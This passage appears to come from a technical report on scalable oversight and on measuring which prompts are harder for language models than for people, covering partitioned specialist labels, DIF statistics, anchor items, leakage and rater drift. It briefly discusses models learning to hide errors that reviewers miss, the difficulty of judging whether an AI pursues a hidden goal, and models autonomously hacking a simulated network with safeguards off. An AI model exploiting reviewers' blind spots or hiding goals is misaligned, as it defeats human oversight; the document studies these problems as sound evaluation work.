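The test provides little evidence about items beyond the raters' competence. Shi and colleagues removed questions that required professional knowledge, and they counted earlier raters' preferences as the correct choices. The interface may help people reach the usual verdict more reliably, but the experiment couldn't show whether it helps them reject a popular verdict that is wrong.

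In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) ask specialists to judge only what falls within their own field. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what disease a patient has but may be sure it isn't heart disease. When each option in a question belongs to a different field, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the option in that specialist's field is the answer. A "yes" supplies the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one option.

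The "no" answers are enough to estimate a model's accuracy. If the model is wrong, the chance that it chose the particular option that the specialist ruled out is 1/(K − 1). The developer can therefore count how often the model chose a ruled-out option and multiply by K − 1 to get its error rate. In symbols, if q is the share of questions on which the model avoided the ruled-out option, then

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

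With four options and q = 90%, the model's accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

Because these answers carry less information than full labels, the developer needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) of them to match the precision of n full labels, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is nearly four times as many with four options and an accuracy of 70%, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

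A model's estimated accuracy on a set of medical abstracts was 70.4% using full labels and 68.8% using only ruled-out options. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimates were 19% and 11% respectively, and the second had a standard error of about 16 points.

No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the "no" answers from the known correct answers, so every "no" was right. Specialists make mistakes, and the formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1. With 16 options, an error of one percentage point in q changes the estimated accuracy by 15 points. The method estimates a model's accuracy over many questions but does not confirm any single answer, since an option that one specialist's "no" does not rule out may still be wrong.

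Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that some research tasks may stay hard to supervise even when people split them up. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, covers tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its main example is judging, from a large body of research, how likely a new AI system is to be pursuing a hidden goal.

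Some parts of that task are themselves hard to judge. Somebody has to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and experts may disagree about this too. Somebody also has to combine the parts. Suppose ten studies each suggest that the system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. Reviewers who check the studies one at a time could easily miss the shared assumption. Asking specialists to rule out answers wouldn't help much, because there is no fixed list of answers and the assumption may fall outside all their fields.

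Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. If developers reward a model for research that reviewers approve, it learns to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so the mistakes that are left tend to be those reviewers miss.

No experiment has yet shown how serious this problem is. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a task is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody knows how often this is true for this kind of research. They propose testing such methods on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and using the experts' verdicts to check whether the non-experts' judgments have improved.

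## Testing whether an item is harder for models than for people

Developers often guess which prompts a model will fail from which prompts people find hard. This works only if people and models struggle with the same items, and differential item functioning (DIF) is the standard way to test that. In *A DIF Primer*, written for the American test maker ETS, Zieky (2003) says an item has DIF when people from different groups, with about equal knowledge and skill, perform substantially differently on it. Examiners usually compare groups such as men and women, but the same method works with people as one group and language models as the other.

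### DIF and average scores

A question has differential item functioning (DIF) if models do worse on it than people who do equally well on the rest of the test. Models that are bad at chemistry will do worse than students on most chemistry questions, but that is a difference in ability rather than DIF.

In this invented example, 1,000 people and 200 models take a test, and the developer sorts them into three bands by their scores on every item except the one being tested.

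| Score on the other items | People | Correct | Models | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 40% | 25 | 16% |
| Middle | 300 | 70% | 25 | 40% |
| High | 200 | 90% | 150 | 72% |
| All | 1,000 | 59% | 200 | 61% |

On average, models do slightly better than people on this item, but within every band they do much worse. Their overall average is higher because three quarters of the models are in the top band.

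### The Mantel-Haenszel method

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio. Call the numbers of people who got the item right and wrong in a band R₁ and R₀, the numbers of models F₁ and F₀, and the band's total n. Then

α = Σ(R₁F₀/n) / Σ(F₁R₀/n),

where each sum runs over the bands. In the middle band, 210 people were right and 90 wrong, while 10 models were right and 15 wrong. The band adds 210 × 15/325 = 9.7 to the top sum and 10 × 90/325 = 2.8 to the bottom one. Over all three bands, α is 39.3/11.2 = 3.5, so a person's odds of success are 3.5 times those of a model with a similar score. The natural logarithm of 3.5 is 1.25, so the item is 1.25 logits harder for models.

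ETS multiplies this logarithm by −2.35, as Maeda and Lu (2025) explain in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*. The example comes to −2.94, where the minus sign means that the item is harder for the second group, here the models. Zieky gives the thresholds for ETS's three classes, which ignore the sign:

| Class | Size on the ETS scale | Size in logits |
|---|---|---|
| A (little or no DIF) | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 | Below 0.43 |
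| B (small to moderate) | Everything between A and C | |
| C (large) | At least 1.5, and significantly greater than 1 | At least 0.64 |

The standard error in the example is about 0.53 on the ETS scale, so the gap of 2.94 is significantly greater than 1 and the item is in class C. Gaps this large are rare between groups of students. In Maeda and Lu's data on 42,176 American school test items, only about 6% had a gap of at least 1 between boys and girls, in either direction.

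The classes need a minimum gap size because, with enough people and models, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. *An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis* points out that the same gap produces a larger test statistic in a larger sample.

With few models, the significance rule is hard to meet. Suppose 1,000 people and all the models fall in the middle band, where the people succeed 70% of the time and the models 40%. The estimate is then −2.94, and it would take 17 unrelated models, each trying the item once, for it to be significantly greater than 1 in absolute value. An estimate of exactly −1.5 would take about 340 models. This helps explain why *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the class C rule often misses DIF even in large samples.

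### Logistic regression, IRT and small numbers of models

Mantel-Haenszel assumes that the gap is about the same at every level of ability. If weak models do worse than matched people and strong models do better, the two gaps can cancel out. Logistic regression can detect this. For each item, it fits

logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G),

where R is the score on the other items and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a model. If β₂ is not zero but β₃ is, the gap in logits is the same at every score, which psychometricians call uniform DIF. If β₃ is not zero, the gap changes with ability.

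The IRT version estimates each item's difficulty separately for people and models, puts both estimates on one scale, and subtracts. It then divides each difference by its standard error, √(SE²_people + SE²_models). With 20 models and one attempt each, SE_models alone is at least 0.45 logits, so a gap below about 0.9 logits would not be significant at the 5% level.

For a few dozen unrelated models and thousands of people, Mantel-Haenszel with two or three wide bands is the most practical choice, because it estimates only one number per item. Logistic regression becomes worthwhile with more models, and a full IRT comparison needs many models as well as many people. According to Maeda and Lu, DIF analysis usually requires hundreds, if not thousands, of test-takers per group.

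A developer with only one or two models can estimate item difficulties from people's answers alone. The model's overall score gives its ability on the human scale, and the human difficulties then predict its success rate on each item. If the prediction is 70% and the model gets 40% of 64 rollouts right, the gap is clearly real for that model, but other models may not show it. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (2024) applies a similar idea to whole answer sheets, measuring how far each one departs from an IRT model of human responses. This measure separated people's answers from those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

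All these methods need people and models whose abilities overlap. If the weakest model beats the best person, no person can be matched with a model. Even with some overlap, matching on a short test works poorly when one group is much more able, because a high score from the weaker group is more likely to be partly luck. Items can then seem to favour the more able group when they have no DIF.

### Choosing anchor items

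If half the items on a test are unusually hard for models, a matching score based on the whole test understates the models' ability and makes the other items look unusually easy for them. Analysts therefore match on anchor items, which they assume are equally hard for models and people of the same ability.

Suppose that separate Rasch fits to people and models, each with an average difficulty of zero, give five items. Items 1 to 3 come out 0.50 logits easier for models than for people, and items 4 and 5 come out 0.75 logits harder. The DIF estimates depend on which items the analyst treats as anchors:

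| Anchors | DIF of items 1–3 | DIF of items 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | −0.50 | +0.75 |
| Items 1–3 | 0 | +1.25 |
| Items 4–5 | −1.25 | 0 |

When all five items are anchors, every item shows enough DIF to fall in class B or C. Purification is meant to correct this. Zieky reports that analysts at ETS run a preliminary analysis, remove items with high DIF from the matching score, and run the analysis again. Here, removing items 4 and 5 would give the results in the second row.

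Zwick found that purification improves DIF detection when most of the DIF is in one direction, but can reduce detection when DIF in the two directions is balanced. Zwick still recommends purification when nothing is known about the likely pattern.

IRT analysts often build the anchor set in stages. *Assessing measurement equivalence of the Danish and Dutch Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire*, which compares patients in two countries, first fits one set of item parameters to both groups while letting their average levels differ. It then keeps that common scale, lets every item's parameters vary by group, and chooses the items with no significant difference between groups as anchors. Finally, it holds the anchors' parameters equal across groups and tests the other items. This method is risky with few models, because an item can be chosen as an anchor only because there is too little data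 to detect its DIF.

### Testing many items at once

If a developer tests 200 items at the 5% level and none has DIF, the test will still flag about ten of them. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of those flags may be false.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 200 items would need a p-value below 0.00025. This makes even one false flag unlikely but misses many real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × (its rank)/200, and flags every item up to that point. This keeps the expected share of false flags among all flags at or below 5%. A developer who uses flags to decide which items to review can usually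 tolerate that share, because each false flag leads to only one unnecessary review.

### Six chatbots and two exams

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used differential item functioning to compare people directly with language models. They used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high school students and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. The chatbots were an older and a newer version of each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The researchers gave each chatbot the whole test as a PDF 20 times, and each time it returned a list of final answers.

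Logistic regression flagged 20 of the 62 items. Two chemistry experts then looked for reasons behind the chemistry flags. These are four of the items:

| What the item requires | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that table salt is made of ions, not atoms | 56.3% | 86.5% |
| Applying conservation of mass to a whole system | 48.4% | 97.9% |
| Reading partial diagrams of particles in solution | 91.8% | 47.9% |
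| Seeing that equal conditions let gas volumes stand for amounts | 78.3% | 36.5% |

The chatbots averaged 76% on the test and the students 71%, so the difference in overall ability is far too small to explain these gaps. The experts concluded that chatbots did well on items where a formal rule corrects a common misconception, and badly on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. But the experts knew which items were flagged and in which direction, and they didn't check unflagged items for the same features. The chatbots' poor performance on diagrams may also be partly due to difficulty reading PDFs.

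Mantel-Haenszel flagged 46 items, including all 20 flagged by logistic regression, but the two methods' published results give opposite directions for those 20. The most likely explanation is that a label was reversed in the Mantel-Haenszel results, since the logistic regression directions match the raw success rates.

To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of 60 people and repeated the analysis 50 times. On the entrance exam, logistic regression never flagged any items. Mantel-Haenszel flagged many items once or twice, so the researchers considered that method too noisy to rely on. But their counts come to a false alarm rate of about 3%, below the 5% that the significance threshold allows. Logistic regression probably flagged fewer items mainly because its minimum effect size was harder to reach.

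On the chemistry test, logistic regression repeatedly flagged three items by mistake. Success on each was almost unrelated to success on the rest of the test (correlations of 0.04 to 0.11), so the paper recommends testing only items with a correlation of at least 0.2.

A more serious problem is that the chatbot group contained only six models, each run 20 times. The random groups couldn't reveal this because they contained 60 different people. Repeated runs don't add independent test-takers, so the flags are good evidence about these six chatbots but weak evidence about others. Older and newer versions may also differ in which items are hard for them.

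### Word puzzles and marking

Other studies compare human and model difficulty without matching on ability. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players make words from seven letters and must use the central letter in every word. They had each word's success rate among 10,000 human solvers per puzzle and ran 39 configurations of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini.

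The rank correlation between a word's difficulty for people and how often models missed it was 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model. Rank correlation isn't affected by one group being better overall, so these low values reflect a real difference in which words are hard. People found "data", "loll" and "acai" 83–91% of the time, but 94–98% of the configurations missed them. Most of the nine Claude and GPT configurations must have missed them too, so the failures aren't just a weakness of Qwen. Word length also affected models much more than people. From short words to long ones, the success rate fell by a factor of 1.3 for people and by up to 71 for small models.

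The human figures may be too high, because the website offers hints such as the first two letters of remaining words. Models also had to list as many words as they could in one response, so they may have missed some because they stopped early. Zhou and colleagues simulated students taking exams by listing the skills each student had mastered. They note that when models answer exam questions directly, the order of difficulty is often largely the same as for people, but how closely it matches varies widely between subjects and tests.

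Models and people also differ in which responses are hard for them to judge. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored schoolchildren's short answers to the same ten questions. It measured success by a model's agreement with human scores, with larger disagreements counting for more. Agreement among human scorers on a question had no detectable effect on how well models scored it, and some of the questions that were easiest for people to score were among the hardest for models.

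This means a developer can't assume an AI judge will be reliable wherever human raters agree. It doesn't show that the two kinds of scoring difficulty are unrelated, because the comparison has only ten questions, however many model results there are. With ten points, even a correlation of 0.6 isn't significant at the 5% level.

### The same benchmark in eleven languages

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the method only to models. They tested whether translation makes a particular problem harder or easier, beyond the language's overall effect on difficulty. Their main benchmark, MGSM, has 250 grade-school mathematics problems translated into several languages. They ran 102 open models on it in 11 languages and treated each language version as a group, so every group contained the same models.

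The study fitted a Rasch model for each language and chose as anchors the quarter of the problems (63) whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. For each of the other 187, it calculated the shift in difficulty from English, corrected for the anchors' average shift, and used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to account for multiple testing. On average, 48.3% of the tested problems had significant differential item functioning (DIF). The rate ranged from 34% to 63% across languages and was highest in Swahili and Telugu.

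The tested problems were by design the less stable ones. If none of the anchors has DIF, the rate for the whole benchmark is about 36%. Many open models also descend from a few base models, so the significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence. Still, random error can't explain most of the result, because the average shift was 1.14 logits, and the standard error of a shift with 102 independent models is about 0.3 for problems of medium difficulty.

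A high correlation in difficulty between languages didn't rule out differential item functioning (DIF) in individual items. On a second benchmark, a translated version of MMLU, difficulty ranks were more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects. Yet science and mathematics questions had the highest rate of DIF among the subject groups, at 45%. If item difficulties are widely spread, they can shift a lot between languages and still keep roughly the same order.

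Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the affected items. This would let translators start with a list of particular problems instead of rechecking the whole benchmark.

### If no item can be trusted as an anchor

Critics can object that DIF between people and models has no definite meaning, because nobody knows of any item that is equally hard for both. They are partly right. If every item were 1 logit harder for models than for people of equal ability, the data would look exactly the same as if the models were 1 logit less able and no item had DIF. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* notes that results can mislead if the anchors have DIF, and that purification implicitly assumes a reasonably large set of items without DIF.

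That assumption is easier to defend for two groups of students, who learn from similar lessons, than for students and models. Dhar and colleagues face the problem even though every group contains the same models. They concede in an appendix that matching on ability is ill-defined in their setting, because the language itself affects overall performance.

The difference between two items' DIF doesn't depend on the anchors. In the five-item example, items 4 and 5 are 1.25 logits above items 1 to 3 in every row of the table. Relative to the other three, then, items 4 and 5 are harder for models than for people, but the data can't establish which of the two sets is abnormal. The choice of anchors affects percentages such as 48.3% but not the ranking of items from "harder for people" to "harder for models".

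A developer may need only the ranking to decide which prompts to check. If the number of flags matters, the developer can repeat the analysis with several plausible sets of anchors and keep only the flags that appear every time.

### Using flags to direct human attention

A flag means that an item's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for models, not that the item is faulty. Zieky gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Matching people on total score mostly matches them on algebra, so the geometry questions may show DIF even though they are fair. Similarly, a diagram question that chatbots fail may be an excellent test of reading diagrams, and deleting it would hide the chatbots' weakness.

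Some items are flagged because their reference answer is wrong. Such an item looks unusually hard for models if they find the true answer more often than people do. It therefore makes sense to recheck the reference answers of flagged items, though many will turn out to be correct.

Models can still do better than people on a flagged item. Suppose the average person solves an item half the time, and a model's ability is 2 logits higher. From the human results, a developer would expect the model to succeed 88% of the time. If the item is 1.25 logits harder for models, the model will actually succeed 68% of the time. It still beats the average person, but it fails 32% of the time instead of the expected 12%. A developer who checks only items that people find hard would miss most of those failures.

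Whether a flagged item is harder for models or for people affects who should label it. On the diagram item, almost any student could have corrected the chatbots. On the conservation-of-mass item, where students were right 48% of the time and chatbots 98%, a typical student's correction would usually have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Only an expert's label would be worth buying for that item, and it would rarely change the chatbots' answer.

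New prompts have no human or model results to compare. Maeda and Lu trained a text model to predict DIF between groups of students from an item's wording, and it explained 4% to 32% of the variation, depending on the groups. Many of the words it associated with DIF came from minor topics that the test was meant to cover. These studies include no similar predictor for DIF between people and models, so a developer would first have to collect human and model results on a sample of prompts.

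## How difficulty estimates change as models improve

A developer who estimates the difficulty of a set of prompts in January and tests a new model on them in June will usually find different pass rates. There are four possible reasons for the change, and one of them leaves the January estimates correct.

| What changed | The old difficulty estimates | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ability rose | Still correct | The log-odds of success rise equally on every item |
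| Some items became easier relative to others | Wrong for those items | New models gain more on some items than on others |
| An item leaked into training data | Wrong for models trained on it | A reworded version is still hard |
| Raters became stricter | Responses look worse than they are | Old, unchanged responses also get worse verdicts |

A raw pass rate can't separate these causes. Methods that discount old rollouts, such as MoPPS, keep the estimate up to date whatever the cause, but they don't identify it.

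### When only ability rises

Suppose a model's ability rises from 0 to 2 logits and the Rasch model holds. The last two columns give the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both successes and failures, as GRPO requires.

| Difficulty, b | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Mixed group before | Mixed group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 98% | 64% | 14% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 99% | 64% |
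| 2 | 12% | 50% | 64% | 99% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 14% | 64% |

The difficulties haven't changed, but different prompts now deserve attention. The item at b = 0 was the best one for training and for measuring ability, and now the item at b = 2 is. The developer only has to update one number, the model's ability, and recalculate every predicted pass rate, without relabeling anything.

However, the raw gains are misleading because pass rates rose by 38 points on the two middle items and by 10 on the outer two, although the gain was 2 logits on all four.

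An item can go from impossible to routine between two generations of models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute describes its hardest simulated company network, which a model has to break into without human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 completed runs. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and had not planted a weak route. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the other conditions: no internet access, automated defences but no security team, and a setup error that gave the models more initial access than intended.

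Even when one model always fails an item and the next always solves it, the smallest gain that fits those results is moderate. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the newer model's true pass rate could be as low as 78%. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its true pass rate could have been as high as 22%, which is 2.5 logits lower. The real gain may be far larger, but these results can't show how much larger. A single item also can't show whether the newer model is better in general or only at this kind of task.

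Time and cost can still distinguish models that have the same pass rate. GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, both solved the network in every completed run. The median solve took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

### When some items become easier than others

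If one ability explains all progress, the log-odds of success should rise by the same amount on easy and hard items. Some results look very different. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve finding security flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. The log-odds therefore rose by 2.3, 0.9 and 1.1.

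Part of that difference may come from averaging. If a band contains some challenges that both models solve and others that neither can solve, its average will change little even when ability rises a lot. The difficulty labels also didn't match what was hard for Sol, which did slightly better on the "hard" challenges than on the "easy" ones.

A more common claim is that progress has shifted toward harder tasks. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this first on data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Each task is labelled with the time a human expert needs. The table shows how fast success rates rose with model release date (in percentage points per year) before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview. The last column is the prediction of a Rasch model in which ability rises and task difficulties stay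 fixed.

| Time a human expert needs | Before | After | After, as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | About 0 | 2 |
| 1–4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4–15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15–60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1–4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

The fastest improvement shifted from tasks of 1–4 minutes to tasks of 15–60 minutes, and the Rasch model predicts the same shift. As in the four-item example, a pass rate changes most when it is near the middle of its range. As models improve, harder tasks enter that middle range and easy ones approach 100%, where they have no room to improve. This explains most of the apparent shift toward hard tasks.

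The prediction is 14 points too high for tasks of 1–4 minutes and 8 points too low for those over 4 hours, so there may be some extra progress on the hardest tasks. But the METR data can't show whether that progress comes from the models. An agent runs inside a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. Developers improve harnesses too, and they almost always run new models in new harnesses. When Meng and colleagues looked for a single harness that covered both periods on METR's longest tasks, they were left with only one model from the later period, and it wasn't trained for reasoning. SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix, has the same problem and very few hard tasks. Researchers can't fill the gap now by running the old models in new harnesses, because companies no longer offer the leading closed models from before September 2024.

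### The CurveShift test on programming problems

Meng and colleagues avoided harnesses by using LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. The model writes code directly from the problem statement. The difficulty labels come from the contests, so they don't depend on any model's results. The data cover 66 dated model entries and 1,055 problems (322 easy, 383 medium and 350 hard). The overall pass rates are 83% for easy problems, 45% for medium and 18% for hard.

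The analysis has two steps. The first estimates each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone and then freezes it, so that success on hard problems can't raise the ability estimate. The second fits the results on the hard problems with

logit P(correct) = αθ + c + δ × post,

where θ is the frozen ability, c is how easy the particular problem is, and post is 1 for models released since September 2024 and 0 for earlier ones. The number of interest is δ, the extra log-odds that newer models have on hard problems beyond what their easy and medium results predict.

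Meng and colleagues chose a value for α, the discrimination of the hard problems, rather than estimating it. Newer models mostly have higher abilities, so a steeper curve on hard problems would give them nearly the same advantage as a positive δ, and the data can't reliably separate the two. With α = 1, which makes hard problems as discriminating as the others, they estimated δ at 0.45. The same procedure gave about 0.08 in simulations with no true effect, and correcting for this bias lowers the estimate to 0.40. A δ of 0.40 would raise an 18% solve rate on hard problems to about 25%.

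With α = 0.83, which Meng and colleagues consider closer to the truth, δ rises to 0.74. It falls to zero only if hard problems are about 20% more discriminating than the rest.

The result doesn't come simply from newer models using more computation per attempt, because ten attempts helped the older ones very little. The older models solved 3.8% of hard problems per attempt and 7.0% at least once in ten attempts, while newer models solved 27.6% in a single attempt. Leaked problems are also an unlikely cause. When Meng and colleagues kept only problems that appeared after a model's release, which left about 15% of the data, the uncorrected estimate rose to 0.67.

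The effect may not extend to other developers' models. Resampling problems gives a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.67, but resampling whole model families gives an uncorrected interval of −0.25 to 0.73. Without OpenAI's models, the uncorrected estimate drops from 0.45 to 0.15.

An error of 0.40 logits is small for deciding where human attention goes. On a single item, ETS would class it as little or no differential item functioning. A developer who predicted the pass rate on hard prompts from the easy and medium ones would expect 18% and find 25%, and scoring a sample of hard prompts would reveal the difference. But the error may grow as a calibration ages. When Meng and colleagues replaced the before-and-after split with a steady trend, they found an extra gain on hard problems of about 1 logit a year.

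### When items leak

A leaked item becomes easier only for the models that trained on it. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that testing for differential item functioning (DIF) between models that could have seen an item and models that couldn't rarely works. In one set of 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks were older than every model, so those nine had no unexposed models for comparison. In a larger set, the unexposed models were few, old and too weak to match with the others on ability.

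Xiao and Cheng instead compared each model's accuracy on the original wording of questions with its accuracy on paraphrases. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while a model that memorised the questions should do better on the originals. They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Training on test questions widened the gap by 18.7 percentage points on average, while training on legitimate practice questions didn't widen it.

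These figures are relative to a clean model's gap, which matters because rewording can change an item's difficulty. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the best ending for a short passage, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. The method also fails to detect models that trained on the paraphrases themselves, though newly written items of the same kind did detect them.

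Ranking 47 public models on original items and on paraphrased items gave almost identical results, with a correlation of 0.997. This is reassuring for choosing between models, but less so for deciding which prompts to check. A memorised prompt looks solved, so it drops off the list for human review. Similar prompts that the model can't solve may also stay unchecked, because the model's ability looks higher than it is.

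The 47 models are also from earlier generations, such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that leakage worsened sharply within a month and now affects base models, which have had only pretraining. Under its strictest criterion, an item counts as leaked only if the model can reproduce the question, any accompanying material and the reference answer.

Leakage can show up in item parameters. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that leaked multiple-choice questions had lower difficulty and lower discrimination, probably because a weak model that remembers an answer does as well as a strong one. Comparing performance on public and private items is a more direct check. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with 615 public and 205 private items, holds the item parameters fixed and estimates each model's ability separately on the two sets. Across 47 model configurations, the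 two estimates typically differed by about 0.13 logits, and no model had the consistent advantage on public items that leakage would produce.

A developer's own training has the same effect as a leak. After several passes through the data, a model may memorize the answers to its training prompts, so its pass rate on them overstates its ability on new prompts.

### When raters become stricter

The first three changes concern the model and its training data, but verdicts on responses can also change because the raters change. In the many-facet Rasch model, a rise in every rater's severity has the same effect on the ratings as a fall in the quality of every response. The only way to tell the two apart is to have raters judge something that hasn't changed.

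In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found such a case in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can choose one answer, call a tie or vote that "both are bad". The study used 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions, such as dated releases and published weights.

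For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had many votes both early and late in the period, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across the whole site, the share barely changed (19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last), although the models had become much better. People's standards seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved.

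A change in who votes can't explain all of this. Among voters active for at least a month, the same voter's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been. A "voter" here is an internet address, which several people may share.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the prompts got harder, which is difficult to check because the public data don't include their text. The rise was almost the same, at 1.57 points a month, after Chen and colleagues controlled for language, length, topic and several difficulty labels. On easy English prompts, it was 1.30 points a month. Differences that those labels miss could still explain some of the rise.

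Choices between the two answers were much more stable. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change, while "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month. Reward models that learn only from comparisons are therefore less affected by this drift than systems that learn from labels such as "acceptable", where pooling labels from 2023 and 2024 mixes two standards.

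Chen and colleagues also tested a correction. For each of 18 fixed models, they used only the pairs that didn't include that model to estimate how far verdicts had moved each month, then subtracted that estimate from the model's own figures. This cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Most of the drift was therefore common to all the models, so a developer can measure it on some models and remove it from the figures for others. This doesn't prove that raters caused the drift, because the correction would also remove the effect of a general move toward harder prompts. Keeping both the prompts and the responses fixed would rule that out.

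Suppose raters accept 80% of a model's responses in January and 75% of its successor's in July, so the new model looks worse. The raters also judge the same set of stored responses both times, and their acceptance rate for those falls from 80% to 70%. In logits, acceptance fell by 0.54 for the stored responses but only 0.29 between the two models. After correcting for the raters' stricter standard, the new model is better by 0.25 logits.

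### Putting old and new estimates on one scale

Each new calibration has its own zero, so the developer has to link it to the old one. Suppose a developer calibrates items on one set of models in January and on a newer set in June, setting the average ability to zero both times. If the June models are 2 logits more able on average, every stable item will come out 2 logits easier in June.

The difficulties of five anchor items change by −2.1, −1.9, −2.0, −2.0 and −3.5 logits. The first four agree, so the developer adds 2 to every June difficulty. After this adjustment, the fifth item is 1.5 logits easier than it was in January, so it can no longer serve as an anchor, and somebody should check whether it leaked. Averaging all five changes would have given a shift of 2.3 and made every stable item look 0.3 logits harder. The developer can find anchors by looking for items whose difficulty ranks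 move least between dates, as Dhar and colleagues did between languages.

Replacing the whole test at once is riskier, because the two versions may not differ by a constant. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared two versions of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Across the seven models with results on both, the slope of the new version against the old was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Joining the two sets of results without converting them would misstate how fast models were improving.

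Seven models are too few to measure that distortion precisely. Costa estimates that comparisons this small can reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by at least about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 models. A developer can prepare for larger comparisons by keeping old models with downloadable weights, from weak to strong, and running them on every new test. This takes computing time but no human time if a program can score the answers.

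### A maintenance routine and its cost

The routine below assumes that a reference answer takes 20 minutes, as for the geometry problems in the earlier invented example, and that comparing two long responses takes 419 seconds, as it did for the raters in CH-Wang and colleagues' study.

| Task | How often | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Check reference answers for 60 anchor items | Once | 20 hours |
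| Recheck anchors that behave unusually | At each new model version | About 1 hour |
| Judge 200 frozen response pairs | Every six months | 23 hours |
| Replace anchors that have become too easy | Over a year | 7 hours |

The anchors should be private, stay out of training and cover a range of difficulties that extends well above the current model's ability. Each new version of the model attempts every anchor 64 times, and a program scores the answers.

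If the anchors all shift together by more than about 0.5 logits, which moves a 50% pass rate to 62%, the developer updates its estimate of the model's ability and recalculates the other pass rates. If some anchors move differently from the rest, people should recheck those. For an anchor with a pass rate near 50%, a departure of 0.7 logits is about two standard errors. Roughly three stable anchors in 60 will depart by at least two standard errors by chance, which is why the table includes an hour for rechecking. A full recalibration makes sense only when several unrelated models show the same departures, because departures in a single model may be quirks of that model. Difficulty probes also need checking after training, since Lugoloobi and Russell's probe for grade-school problems weakened as the model learned.

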